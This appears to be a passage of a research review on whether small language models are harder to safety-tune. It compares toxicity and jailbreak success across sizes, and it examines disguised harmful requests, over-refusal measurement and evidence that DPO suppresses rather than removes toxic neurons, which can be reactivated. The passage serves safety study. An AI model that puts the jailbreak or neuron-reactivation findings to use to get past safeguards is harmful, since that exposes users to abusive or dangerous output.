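Toxicity in the base models shows no steady trend with size, and safety tuning brought it to practically zero at all four sizes. Because the results were so similar, the test can't show which size was harder to tune. It does show that a 7B model can stop producing this kind of toxicity almost completely after an intensive training recipe, even one that relied heavily on a larger model's answers.

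### What the Allen Institute did with Tulu 2

Tulu 2 is a more direct test of borrowed settings, because its developers used the same DPO settings at 7B, 13B and 70B. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a learning rate of 0.0000005, a $\beta$ of 0.1, batches of 32 pairs and three passes through the data. The developers took these values from Zephyr, the DPO-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and were surprised by how well they worked at larger sizes.

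Jain and colleagues' explanation assumes that small models suffer because developers didn't tune their settings separately. In this family the settings came from a 7B model, so by that reasoning the 13B and 70B models should have suffered more. That agrees with the 2024 benchmark's four-language scores, where the 7B model was the least toxic. In the earlier instruction-tuning stage, the developers did adjust the learning rate by size, halving it for the largest model, the 70B. Meta also halved the rate when it trained its largest reward model, which had 70B parameters.

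The pairs were off-policy for every model size because they came from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers already written by other language models. If a small model could learn nothing about its own behaviour from such pairs, DPO should have left the 7B model about as toxic as before.

Ivison and colleagues tested their models on ToxiGen with prompts that invite hateful text. They used the original prompts and a different procedure from Meta's, so the percentages below aren't comparable with those above. Besides the final recipe, they tried an older mix of instruction data and QLoRA, a training method that saves memory by compressing the model and training only a small set of added parameters.

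| ToxiGen, toxic outputs | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 77.3% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Older instruction data | 39.9% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| Newer instruction data (Tulu 2) | 7.0% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Newer data, trained with QLoRA | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Newer data, then DPO | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

DPO cut the 7B model's toxic outputs from 7.0% to 0.5%, so what it learned from other models' answers carried over to its own. The 13B and 70B models' rates fell by less than a percentage point, but they were already low.

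The row for the older data is some of the best evidence for the 2024 conjecture on the *residual harm* reading. The 7B model started out less toxic than the 70B model, but after training on the same mix it still produced toxic text in two out of five outputs, while the 70B model produced none. Alone, these results would have looked like a strong effect of size. But the gap shrank to 6.5 points with newer data and to 0.3 points after DPO. Neither mix was designed mainly for safety. The newer one combines general instructions, conversations, code and scientific text, much of it written by OpenAI's models, and none of its listed sources is a dedicated safety dataset.

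A recipe can also seem to fix the small model or leave it unchanged, depending on the test prompts. After instruction tuning on the newer data, the 13B model was less toxic than the 7B on ToxiGen but more toxic on the 2024 benchmark's multilingual web text. DPO on the 7B model sharply reduced toxic outputs on ToxiGen but slightly raised average toxicity on the 2024 benchmark.

### Same size, different training

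If the training recipe matters more than size, models of the same size should also differ greatly, and Zephyr is the clearest case. It has seven billion parameters, like the smallest Tulu 2 model, and its developers used the same DPO settings and preference data. On Ivison and colleagues' version of ToxiGen, 64.0% of Zephyr's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.5% for the Tulu 2 model after DPO. This gap is wider than any between sizes in the table. The two models have different base models and were trained on different instruction data. The comparison can't separate the effects of these, but something other than size and the DPO recipe had a large effect.

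*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later study, tested the effect of preference data by applying DPO to the same starting model, the 13B Tulu 2 before DPO, with each of 14 preference datasets separately. Its safety score, where higher is better, averages ToxiGen and XSTest, the latter of which also checks for needless refusals. The starting model scored 91.8, and the tuned models ranged from 58.1 to 93.1.

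This range overstates how much the choice of data helped. Twelve of the datasets gave scores between 89.5 and 93.1, and the best improved on the starting model by only 1.3 points. The two that did serious damage came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chat models, and Ivison and colleagues suggest that these volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If a developer used one of these two datasets for a small model and a better one for a large model, size would appear to have a strong effect that was actually due to the data.

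The same study compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, using the same starting model and preference data for both. This comparison is relevant to the off-policy mechanism because PPO trains on the model's own answers, while DPO trains on fixed ones.

| Preference data | DPO, safety | PPO, safety |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 |
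| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO was better for safety by 2.3 points on average, but this advantage came entirely from Chatbot Arena, and without that dataset PPO was worse by 0.2 points. Both methods made the model less safe when trained on Chatbot Arena, but PPO did less damage. Training on the model's own answers therefore brought no general safety benefit at 13B. This doesn't rule out a benefit for smaller models or for models that are still very toxic, because this model started at 91.8 and had little room to improve.

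Another result from the study weakens the idea that the source of the answers matters most. When Ivison and colleagues compared different parts of UltraFeedback, the way the answers were rated affected overall performance more than the quality of the models that wrote them. Ratings of separate qualities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, worked better than a single overall judgement. Replacing a 13B reward model with a 70B one. improved the 13B model's average performance only slightly, from 62.2 to 62.8. Both findings concern averages over many abilities, though, and toxicity could behave differently.

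Jain and colleagues compared two chat versions of Gemma 7B, one tuned on human preferences and one on preferences generated by an AI system. The AI-tuned version was less toxic in English, and the human-tuned version was less toxic in the remaining languages. They point out that an AI judge may rate toxicity much as Perspective API does, so a model trained on the judge's preferences could score well partly for that reason. Because the preference-tuning method had made so little difference in their tests, they concluded that the preference data might matter more.

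Pretraining is also part of the recipe. Meta deliberately left toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data, and its classifier labelled about 0.2% of the sampled English documents as toxic. *Llama 2* reports that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples to reach a reasonable level of safety, which agrees with the 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues. Changing how heavily they filter pretraining data gives developers another way to make a small model easier or harder to correct without changing its size.

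### Developers' tuning and what later training undoes

Comparing models' toxicity before and after their developers tuned them shows how much the starting point and the developer matter. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on 2,400 prompts. Most of the prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, including 1,000 chosen for severe toxicity, and 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. The models wrote at most 50 tokens per prompt, and a hate-speech classifier judged each output.

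The researchers then trained the chat models further on Dolly, the general instruction dataset, which isn't meant to contain toxic text. They made one pass through its 15,000 examples with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters.

| Toxic outputs | Base model | After developer's tuning | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
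| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

(Microsoft has not released base versions of the Phi models.)

Developers' tuning reduced toxic outputs by 78% and 91% in the two 2B Gemma models, but by only 32% and 47% in the 7B and 8B Llama models. This is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. But Google trained both of the smaller models and Meta both of the larger ones, so their training recipes could explain the whole difference. The Gemma results do show that a model with about two billion parameters can have very little toxicity after ordinary safety tuning, at least on short continuations.

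Llama 2-Chat's 6.3% also contrasts sharply with its 0.00% on Meta's version of ToxiGen. On the 100 prompts about gender, Hawkins and colleagues found 15 toxic outputs from the tuned 7B model and 7 from its base model. Meta's recipe eliminated toxicity on one test but removed only about a third of it on another, so any single before-and-after figure is a poor measure of how hard a model was to correct.

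Fine-tuning on the harmless Dolly dataset then reversed much of the improvement. Toxicity rose in five of the six models, and Llama 2 7B showed no credible change. The rise was largest in the Gemma models, the smallest in the study, but they also had the lowest toxicity beforehand and so the most room to rise. Their larger rise therefore may not mean that small models relapse more easily. Toxicity across the six models ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before this fine-tuning and narrowed to between 5.8% and 8.8% after it.

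Hawkins and colleagues propose two explanations with different predictions. If further training makes a model forget its safety tuning, its toxicity should drift back towards that of its base model. If the models are instead learning the style of the new data, their toxicity should converge on a common level. The paper's figures fit convergence somewhat better. Gemma 2B's toxicity rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, well above its base model's 5.0%, while Llama 2 7B's stayed far below that of its base model. One pass through one dataset can't settle the question, but simple elasticity, the pull back towards pretraining that Ji and colleagues describe, doesn't predict this pattern.

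Results varied just as much after further training by other people. Of two popular variants of Phi-3-mini on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one produced toxic outputs 3.9% of the time and the other 10.0%. Two variants of Gemma 2B did so 2.4% and 6.7% of the time. A version of Llama 2 7B that its developer had "uncensored" reached 10.0%, while a version of Gemma 2 2B with a similar purpose stayed at 0.8%. A survey of small models in circulation would therefore mix the effect of size with the effects of many different training recipes.

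### Whether needing a better recipe is a form of difficulty

Defenders of the conjecture can reply that if small models need a better recipe, that is a sign that they are harder to correct. The Tulu 2 results give this reply some support. All four versions of the training met a target of at most 2% toxic outputs on ToxiGen for the 70B model, while three met it for the 13B model and only one for the 7B model.

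Ivison and colleagues saw the same pattern in general performance. Switching from older to newer instruction data improved average scores by 13% at 7B but by only 1% at 70B, and they suggest that data quality may matter less as models grow. The toxicity results might then reflect a broader rule that poor training hurts small models more, rather than a special difficulty in unlearning harmful behaviour.

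Four versions of one family's training are a small and unsystematic sample, and the pattern doesn't appear in the 2024 benchmark's scores for the same models. The 70B model also had its own learning rate for instruction tuning. If the sensitivity is real, whether it counts as difficulty depends on what one holds fixed. If every size gets the same mediocre recipe, the small model keeps more toxicity, which counts as difficulty on the *residual harm* reading. On the *training effort* reading, a developer could try about ten recipes on a 7B model with the compute needed for one on a 70B model, and only one of them would have to work. The work of collecting better data and checking the results would not shrink in the same way.

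Researchers would have to give each model size the same number of tuning attempts, and compare both the best and the typical results, to tell whether small models lack tuning or capacity. If small models had equally good best results but worse typical ones, size would affect how easily developers find a good recipe, but not what the model can unlearn. If their best results were also worse, tuning alone could not explain the gap. Alon and Dar's narrow image classifiers usually remained at a disadvantage even with settings chosen for each width, so better settings may not remove every effect of size in language models.

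The distinction makes little practical difference to someone who gets only one attempt. A person who tunes a 7B model once, on whatever instruction data is available, may get a result like the one the Allen Institute's developers got with their older data mix. Their 7B model still produced toxic text in two out of five outputs, while the 70B model tuned on the same data produced none.

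## The view that small models fail to recognise harm

Even with better data and settings, training can teach a model to refuse only the requests that it can tell apart from harmless ones. A small model might therefore answer a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm, rather than because it kept behaviour learned from toxic text. "Recognising" harm here means only that the model's internal state differs between a harmful request and a similar harmless one, so that training can link a refusal to the harmful one. This explanation was not one of Jain and colleagues' three, but it is an alternative to the 2024 conjecture. A model that can't recognise harm could answer harmful requests even if safety tuning had removed everything it learned from toxic text, because it would treat them like any other requests.

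### What each account predicts

Researchers can distinguish the habit account from the recognition account by varying how visible the harm is. A plain request states its harmful purpose. A disguised request has the same purpose but is worded to get past safety tuning. A non-toxic prompt, such as the opening of an ordinary news story, contains no harm.

| | Habit account | Recognition account |
|---|---|---|
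| Plain requests | Small models answer more of them | Little difference between sizes, since the harm is obvious |
| Disguised requests | Disguise weakens every size about equally | The gap between sizes widens, until the disguise is good enough to fool large models too |
| Non-toxic prompts | Small models slip into abuse more often | No difference, since the prompt contains no harm to miss |

These predictions aren't strict, because a very weak model may miss even openly stated harm. A model may also fail to recognise that its own continuation is turning abusive, so the recognition account could explain some failures on non-toxic prompts. Unlike the habit account, the recognition account also implies that a model that confuses harmful and harmless requests should refuse too many harmless ones.

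### Attack success from 0.5B to 72B

In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) gave twelve models of widely varying sizes 400 plain requests about cybercrime, fraud, misinformation, harassment and chemical or biological harm, and then the same 400 in disguise. An automated judge decided whether each reply complied with the request. One person rechecked about 80 replies per model, and $\kappa$ measures that person's agreement with the judge beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. The table gives attack success rates for eight of the models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

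| Model | Plain | Disguised | Disguised, minus incoherent replies | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% (9.0–15.3) | 70.8% (66.2–75.0) | 39.7% | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% (6.4–12.0) | 51.2% (46.3–56.1) | 38.9% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% (0.9–3.6) | 12.6% (9.7–16.2) | 11.2% | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% (12.7–19.9) | 65.6% (60.8–70.1) | 40.9% | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% (7.9–14.0) | 53.8% (48.9–58.6) | 36.4% | 0.80 |
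| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% (2.0–5.7) | 17.4% (14.0–21.4) | 15.3% | 0.88 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.8% (3.1–7.4) | 25.4% (21.4–29.9) | 16.2% | 0.85 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (47B) | 6.0% (4.1–8.8) | 41.0% (36.3–45.9) | 35.2% | 0.84 |

Within Qwen and Llama, attack success falls steeply with size on both kinds of request. However, the intervals account only for chance in which requests were sampled, and the judge was least reliable on the models with the highest rates (the correlation between $\kappa$ and the disguised rate is −0.96). Many of the small models' replies were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer (31.1% for the 0.5B Qwen model, compared with 1.4% for the 72B model). Pal therefore ran a harsh check, shown in the fourth column, which subtracts all these replies as if the judge had wrongly counted every one as a success.

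The gap between small and large models remains after this check, but the trend among the smaller ones nearly disappears. The 0.5B and 7B Qwen models end up within a point of each other. The remaining drop is between the models that Pal ran locally, with their parameters rounded to four bits, and the large ones, which Pal accessed through hosting companies. Those companies may add filters, and they used different settings for generating text. Pal acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of size from the effect of how the models were served. The largest Llama model also comes from a different release.

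Two models break the trend. Phi-3.5-mini has only 3.8 billion parameters but answered fewer than half as many disguised requests as Llama 3.2 3B. Pal says this lead over models of similar size depends on how incoherent replies are scored, but the gap is still 20 points under the harsh check. Phi-3.5-mini was also the only local model that always chose the most likely next token, which may have helped it. Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters, did far worse than the 70B Llama model, though this is less surprising if one counts only the 13 billion or so parameters it uses for any one token. It was also the oldest model in the study.

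### Whether disguise hurts small models more

Disguise raised the 0.5B Qwen model's rate by 59.0 percentage points and the 72B model's by only 10.8, which at first looks like strong support for the recognition account. But percentage points exaggerate the difference between models that start at different levels. Pal therefore also compares the change in log-odds:

$$s = \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

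Here $p_1$ is the success rate for plain requests and $p_2$ the rate for disguised ones. Suppose a model refuses whenever its internal signal of harm, plus random noise, exceeds a threshold. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, a disguise that weakens the signal equally in every model produces the same $s$ in each, whatever the model's starting rate. The recognition account predicts a larger $s$ in small models.

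The six smaller models averaged 2.33 and the six larger ones 2.00, a difference of 0.33 with an interval from 0.0 to 0.7. Judge error could account for nearly all of this difference. If the judge caught 90% of true successes and wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies, the difference would shrink to 0.03, but nobody measured these error rates on these replies, so they are assumptions. With the same correction, the smallest model in each of the two families still has an $s$ 0.47 higher than the largest, but that difference is within sampling error.

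Most of the gap between small and large models also appears on plain requests. On the log-odds scale, the gap between the smallest and largest models on plain requests is about 70% as large as on disguised requests in Qwen, and about three quarters as large in Llama. This favours the habit account, or at least the view that small models have weaker safety tuning in general. The evidence is fragile because the 72B model's plain-request rate of 1.8% is about seven replies out of 400.

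*Strata-Sword* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar test with more levels. It sorted harmful requests into three levels according to how much reasoning a model needs to see their purpose. A separate model judged the replies. The table gives attack success rates for requests in English.

| | Plain | Mildly disguised | Heavily disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 50.0% | 49.5% | 73.5% |
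| Vicuna 13B | about 10% | 46.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 38.4% | 38.0% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 10.0% | 22.0% | 69.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 54.0% | 84.0% |
| Mistral Large | 30.0% | 26.0% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 3.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | 5.0% | 41.0% |

(The plain rate for Vicuna 13B follows from its average over the three levels.)

The larger Vicuna model improved greatly on plain requests, where recognition should be easiest, and hardly at all on the others. The Chinese results follow the same pattern, with the rate on plain requests falling from 73% to 33% and both disguised rates moving by less than two points. This is close to the reverse of what the recognition account predicts. The models distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 also gained most on plain requests. Both sizes may have failed to recognise harm under heavy disguise,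 which is consistent with the recognition account, but that can't explain Vicuna's results under mild disguise. Only Mistral fits the account well, with its largest gain on mildly disguised requests.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety follows a scaling law, improving predictably with model size. In their English results, however, the 70B Llama model is less safe than the 8B model, averaging 16.7% against 13.7%.

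Surveys confined to small models don't settle the question either. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025), a test of small models' defences, found that most of them refuse plainly worded harmful requests, with attack success rates around or below 10% in the Llama, Phi, MiniCPM and Qwen series. TinyLlama did much worse than two other models with about a billion parameters, so size alone can't explain its weakness. According to Pal, the paper also found that safety correlated more closely with size for disguised requests than for plain ones, as the recognition account predicts.

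*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) instead compared success rates with general knowledge, measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU. For plain requests, success rates had a correlation of −0.71 with knowledge and −0.21 with size, though the correlation with size could be due to chance. More knowledgeable models therefore tended to be safer, which makes sense if recognising harm takes knowledge. But for disguised requests written by people, where knowledge should matter most, the correlation with knowledge was only −0.33, and size had no detectable effect. Models trained on more text were safer on both kinds of request, so the correlation with knowledge may partly reflect better training.

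### Studies that found no trend, or the opposite one

Some evidence suggests that small models are not generally weaker. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard collection of harmful requests with its own scoring method, found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families from 7B to 70B. Attack success rates were stable within families but varied widely between them. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same scoring to distilled DeepSeek models and found that attack success generally rose with size. The rise was steepest for attacks optimised by computer against the particular model, in one case from 33.4% at 1.5B to 55.3% at 32B. For plain requests, the success rate was 34.4% at 1.5B and between 40.0% and 41.6% at every larger size, so nearly all of the increase came below 7B.

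*SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a similar reversal in Google's Gemma 3, a newer family. The unsafe rate was 6.2% at 1B, 8.6% at 4B, 15.6% at 12B and 14.5% at 27B. The researchers read the replies and found that the larger model often opened with an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full. In one example, the 1B model refused the same request. A model that writes such a warning has evidently detected something wrong with the request, so a failure to recognise harm doesn't explain these replies.

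Several differences in method could explain the conflict. Pal suggests that size matters mainly among very small models, which HarmBench didn't cover. Pal's own Qwen figures count against this, since the disguised rate fell more between 7B and 72B (38.6 points) than between 0.5B and 7B (19.6 points). Pal also points out that HarmBench used the same rule for generating text with every model. The kind of attack is a more likely source of the disagreement. Pal used fixed disguises, while HarmBench and Wu and colleagues included attacks adapted to each model. A large model that resists familiar disguises may have no defence against an attack built for it.

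Results also depend on which plain requests a study uses. Wu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues appear to have tested the same distilled models, yet the 14B version answered 41.6% of plain requests in one study and 10.0% in the other. Zhao and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench, a collection of short, explicit requests. HarmBench also contains requests with supporting context, and the distilled DeepSeek models answered most of these. A larger model could learn to refuse explicit requests without getting better at refusing those with context, and the size trend would then depend on how many of each kind a test contains.

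The judges also apply different standards. HarmBench counts any clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, even an incompetent one, except in the copyright category, where the model must reproduce the protected text. That is also the only category in which success rose in the largest models, probably because the small ones couldn't recall the text. A judge that requires competence makes small models look safer, as with Bowen and colleagues' scores. Pal's judge required the reply to fulfil the request, so its standard probably didn't create the trend in favour of large models.

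*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) removes another source of confusion by scoring only requests that the model refused in their plain form. Applying that rule to Pal's Qwen results would change little. If every request that succeeded in plain form also succeeded when disguised, the success rates among the remaining requests would be 67% for the 0.5B model and 11% for the 72B model.

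An automated judge can also mistake a harmful reply for a safe one because the reply contains the wording of a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found this error in models built to detect harmful content. In each of three model families, the smaller version made the error more often, by six to seven and a half points on average. If large models more often combine a warning with a harmful answer, as Gemma 3 did, such a judge will make them look safer than they are.

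### Whether small models can tell harm apart

The smaller of those detector models were somewhat worse at recognising harm, even though their developers had trained them only for that task. This difference could contribute to the gap in attack success but seems too small to explain all of it.

An older experiment suggests that recognising harm wasn't the main obstacle even at 2.7B parameters. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 people to provoke harmful replies from Anthropic models of 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters. Among models tuned with RLHF, larger ones were harder to provoke, while those without it showed no trend with size.

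In another version, a model wrote 16 replies at each turn, and a separate scorer of the same size picked the two least harmful. This version was the hardest to provoke at every size, with no trend as the models grew. So a 2.7B scorer could tell more harmful replies from less harmful ones well enough to protect a conversation. The 2.7B RLHF model had trained against the same kind of scorer but still wrote more harmful replies. The scorer could recognise harm that the tuned model had not learned to avoid, as the 2024 conjecture would predict.

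This reading is open to doubt because comparing finished replies may be easier than detecting harm in a request. The protected models also often avoided harm by giving evasive replies, and Ganguli and colleagues scored harm with the same kind of preference model that had selected the replies, which favours this method. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that a model with a few billion parameters is too small to distinguish harmful from harmless text.

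A single model can also recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) derived two scores from a model's internal vectors, one for how harmful a request is and one for whether the model will refuse. Many of the harmful requests that models answered still had a positive harmfulness score, so the models had registered the harm. Pal's study of the internal states of two models is less informative on this point. When requests were disguised, the states for refusing and for complying stayed well separated in Phi-3.5-mini but almost merged in Qwen2.5 0.5B. The merging could reflect a loss of recognition or a loss of the link between recognition and refusal.

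By contrast, *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) shows that stating the harm can help models refuse. The researchers took disguised requests that had fully succeeded and added a description of what the user actually wanted. Attack success fell substantially in both Llama and GPT-4.1, so the models could refuse once the purpose was explicit. Some of the fall may come from testing only requests that had already succeeded, since a model's replies vary between attempts. Because GPT-4.1 also benefited, failure to recognise a disguised purpose isn't limited to small models.

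### Teaching small models to reason about safety

If small models fail because they don't identify a request's purpose, training them to do so should help more than training them on more refusals. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, tested this on three models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. A 14B reasoning model explained why each of 10,000 harmful requests broke a safety policy, and the small models learned to reproduce the reasoning and the final answer. (Larger reasoning models were worse teachers.) Shi and colleagues then found disguised requests that each small model still answered, and trained it to reason about those but respond to ordinary questions and undisguised harmful requests without reasoning first.

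For comparison, they trained the same models on the same harmful requests with only the final answers. The table gives attack success rates.

| | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, as released | 4.8% | 42.8% |
| After refusal training | 1.6% | 23.3% |
| After EASE | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, as released | 2.2% | 46.7% |
| After refusal training | 1.6% | 18.5% |
| After EASE | 0.3% | 5.4% |
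| Llama 3.2 3B, as released | 4.8% | 32.5% |
| After refusal training | 0.7% | 12.7% |
| After EASE | 0.3% | 3.4% |

The released models refused nearly all plain requests but answered a third or more of the disguised ones, which fits the recognition account. But refusal training, which doesn't teach models to analyse requests, removed 46% to 61% of the failures on disguised requests, so the released models had not reached the limit of what ordinary safety tuning could teach them. Reasoning then removed most of the remaining failures and reduced ability less. Refusal training lowered average accuracy across three general tests by 1.1 to 3.0 points, while EASE lowered it by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

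EASE also had to teach the models when to reason. They reasoned in response to about 80% of the disguised requests and none of the general test questions, so even the 1.5B model could detect something suspicious before writing any analysis. It may have learned to recognise the style of disguised requests rather than their harm. Testing it on harmless requests with similar wording would help show which it had learned, but the main tests don't include any.

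The gains are probably smaller on unfamiliar requests. The disguised test requests came from the same collection as the data for the second round of training, and the judge that scored the replies had also filtered the training data. On malicious requests from real conversations with ChatGPT, the 1.5B model's rate fell from 17.3% with refusal training to 11.9% with EASE.

If the recognition account is right, the success of EASE means that small models fail to recognise harm largely because they lack training, not because of a fixed limit set by their size. The result also fits the habit account, because reasoning before answering gives a model a chance to depart from its first tendency to comply. But it counts against any version of either account on which a model of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters can't be made much safer. Shi and colleagues tuned no large model for comparison, so their results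 don't show whether small models need more of this training than large ones.

### Refusing a request and avoiding toxic language

Nearly all the evidence in this debate concerns refusal, which is a decision about a request, while the 2024 benchmark measured toxicity, which is a property of the text a model writes, whatever the prompt. A model can fail on refusal alone, by calmly explaining how to commit fraud, or on toxicity alone, by continuing an innocent story with a stream of insults.

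The two measures can therefore rank the same models differently. Only one of Pal's five categories, harassment, is close to toxic language, so a model could greatly improve its overall rate by refusing questions about hacking and fraud while remaining as abusive as before. Refusals can also hide a model's tendencies. If a large model refuses a hostile prompt and a small one continues it, the large model gets a lower toxicity score, but the score doesn't show what it would have written if it had continued.

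Attack success rate alone can't show whether a model recognises harm, because a model that refuses every request scores zero. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures both wrongful refusals and harmful compliance on ToxiGen. Llama 2 7B wrongly refused 6.6% of harmless requests and Llama 3.1 8B 8.6%, while both complied with under 0.12% of harmful ones. Qwen models rarely refused harmless requests. These patterns were more stable within model families than between them, across both releases and sizes, which the researchers attribute to developers' safety training. The paper also describes larger models as somewhat better calibrated, with fewer extreme failures, as would be expected if smaller models are worse at recognising harm.

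Non-toxic prompts would be the clearest test of the recognition account, which predicts that model size has little or no effect on responses to them. The studies of attack success don't use such prompts. The 2024 benchmark includes them, but Jain and colleagues' comparison of safety-tuned model sizes averages over all four bands of prompt toxicity. Scoring the bands separately for each size of Llama 2-Chat and Tulu 2-DPO would show whether the small models produce abusive text in response to non-toxic prompts or only in response to toxic ones.

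## Whether safety tuning removes toxic behaviour or suppresses it

Researchers disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what safety tuning does inside a model. Those who hold the capacity view assume that training has to remove harmful features from a crowded network. Those who think larger models are harder to correct assume that the behaviour stays in the network and can return. If ordinary safety tuning removes little at any model size, proponents of the capacity view need another explanation for why small models would struggle.

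A tuned model can "retain" toxic behaviour in two senses. In the weaker sense, its internal activity still differs between toxic and harmless text, which isn't a fault in itself because a model needs this difference to recognise abuse. In the stronger sense, the parameters that used to produce abuse are still in place and would produce it again if activated. Tuning suppresses toxic behaviour if the outputs improve while those parameters stay the same, and removes it if the parameters can no longer produce abuse. A toxicity score measures only outputs, so researchers have to look inside the model to distinguish suppression from removal.

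### How GPT-2 Medium produces toxic words

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined this in GPT-2 Medium, a base model with 355 million parameters in 24 layers. The model keeps a vector of 1,024 numbers for each token, and every layer adds to it. The researchers first looked for a direction in this vector that represents toxicity. They took 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, averaged the final layer's vectors over each comment, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The direction it learned is the toxicity direction, and it correctly labelled about 94% of the comments held back for testing.

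The next step was to find what pushes the running vector that way. Each layer contains a feed-forward block of 4,096 neurons, and the block's output is a weighted sum:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the running vector. The key vector $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ responds. The neuron adds its value vector $v_i$, scaled by the activation $m_i$. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero.

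Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors that point most closely in the toxicity direction. A value vector makes the tokens whose vectors it matches best more likely, so comparing it with every token's vector shows what it does. One toxic vector in layer 19 promotes swear words, another in the same layer promotes sexual terms, and one in layer 12 promotes words such as "delusional" and "hypocritical".

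The researchers checked whether these vectors cause toxic output by subtracting them from the running vector while the model wrote. They used 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that lead language models to write extremely toxic text. Average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.305 when they subtracted a single value vector, and to 0.245 when they subtracted the toxicity direction itself. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, rose slightly, from 21.7 to between 23.3 and 23.6.

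### What DPO leaves in place

Lee and colleagues then tuned the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote both continuations in each pair, the harmless one normally and the toxic one while the researchers steered it towards the toxicity direction. Training stopped improving the model after about 6,700 pairs, when its average toxicity was 0.208 and its perplexity 23.3.

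The parameters had hardly changed. Every part of the network, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means an identical direction. But the toxic neurons were much less active, because the running vector had shifted slightly by the time it reached them and no longer matched their key vectors as well.

A made-up example shows why this is enough. Suppose a neuron's value vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the token for an insult. Ignoring later layers, the neuron multiplies that token's weight by $e^{0.5m}$, where $m$ is its activation. The factor is about 4.5 at an activation of 3, and falls to about 1.1 if the shift lowers the activation to 0.2. The value vector is unchanged, so it would promote the insult just as strongly if the activation returned to 3.

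The shift comes from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to the shift they cause. This works because most neurons in GPT-2 are inactive at any moment, and an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation rather than zero. Multiplying a negative activation by a change in the opposite direction gives a small push in the direction of the shift, and thousands of these pushes add up to produce it.

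In Llama 2 7B, DPO lowered toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138, and the toxic vectors again remained, but the mechanism differed from GPT-2's. Each neuron in Llama 2 has a gate, a second number that multiplies its activation and can shut it off. DPO lowered both the gates and the activations of the toxic neurons. GPT-2 has no gates, so this difference comes from the architecture and is weak evidence about the effect of size. Lee and colleagues restored all of GPT-2's original toxicity and part of Llama 2's by reactivating a handful of toxic neurons.

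They suspect the changes are so small because DPO penalises drift from the starting model. If so, the strength of that penalty could affect how thoroughly tuning suppresses a behaviour. Meta set it higher for the smaller Llama 2-Chat models.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

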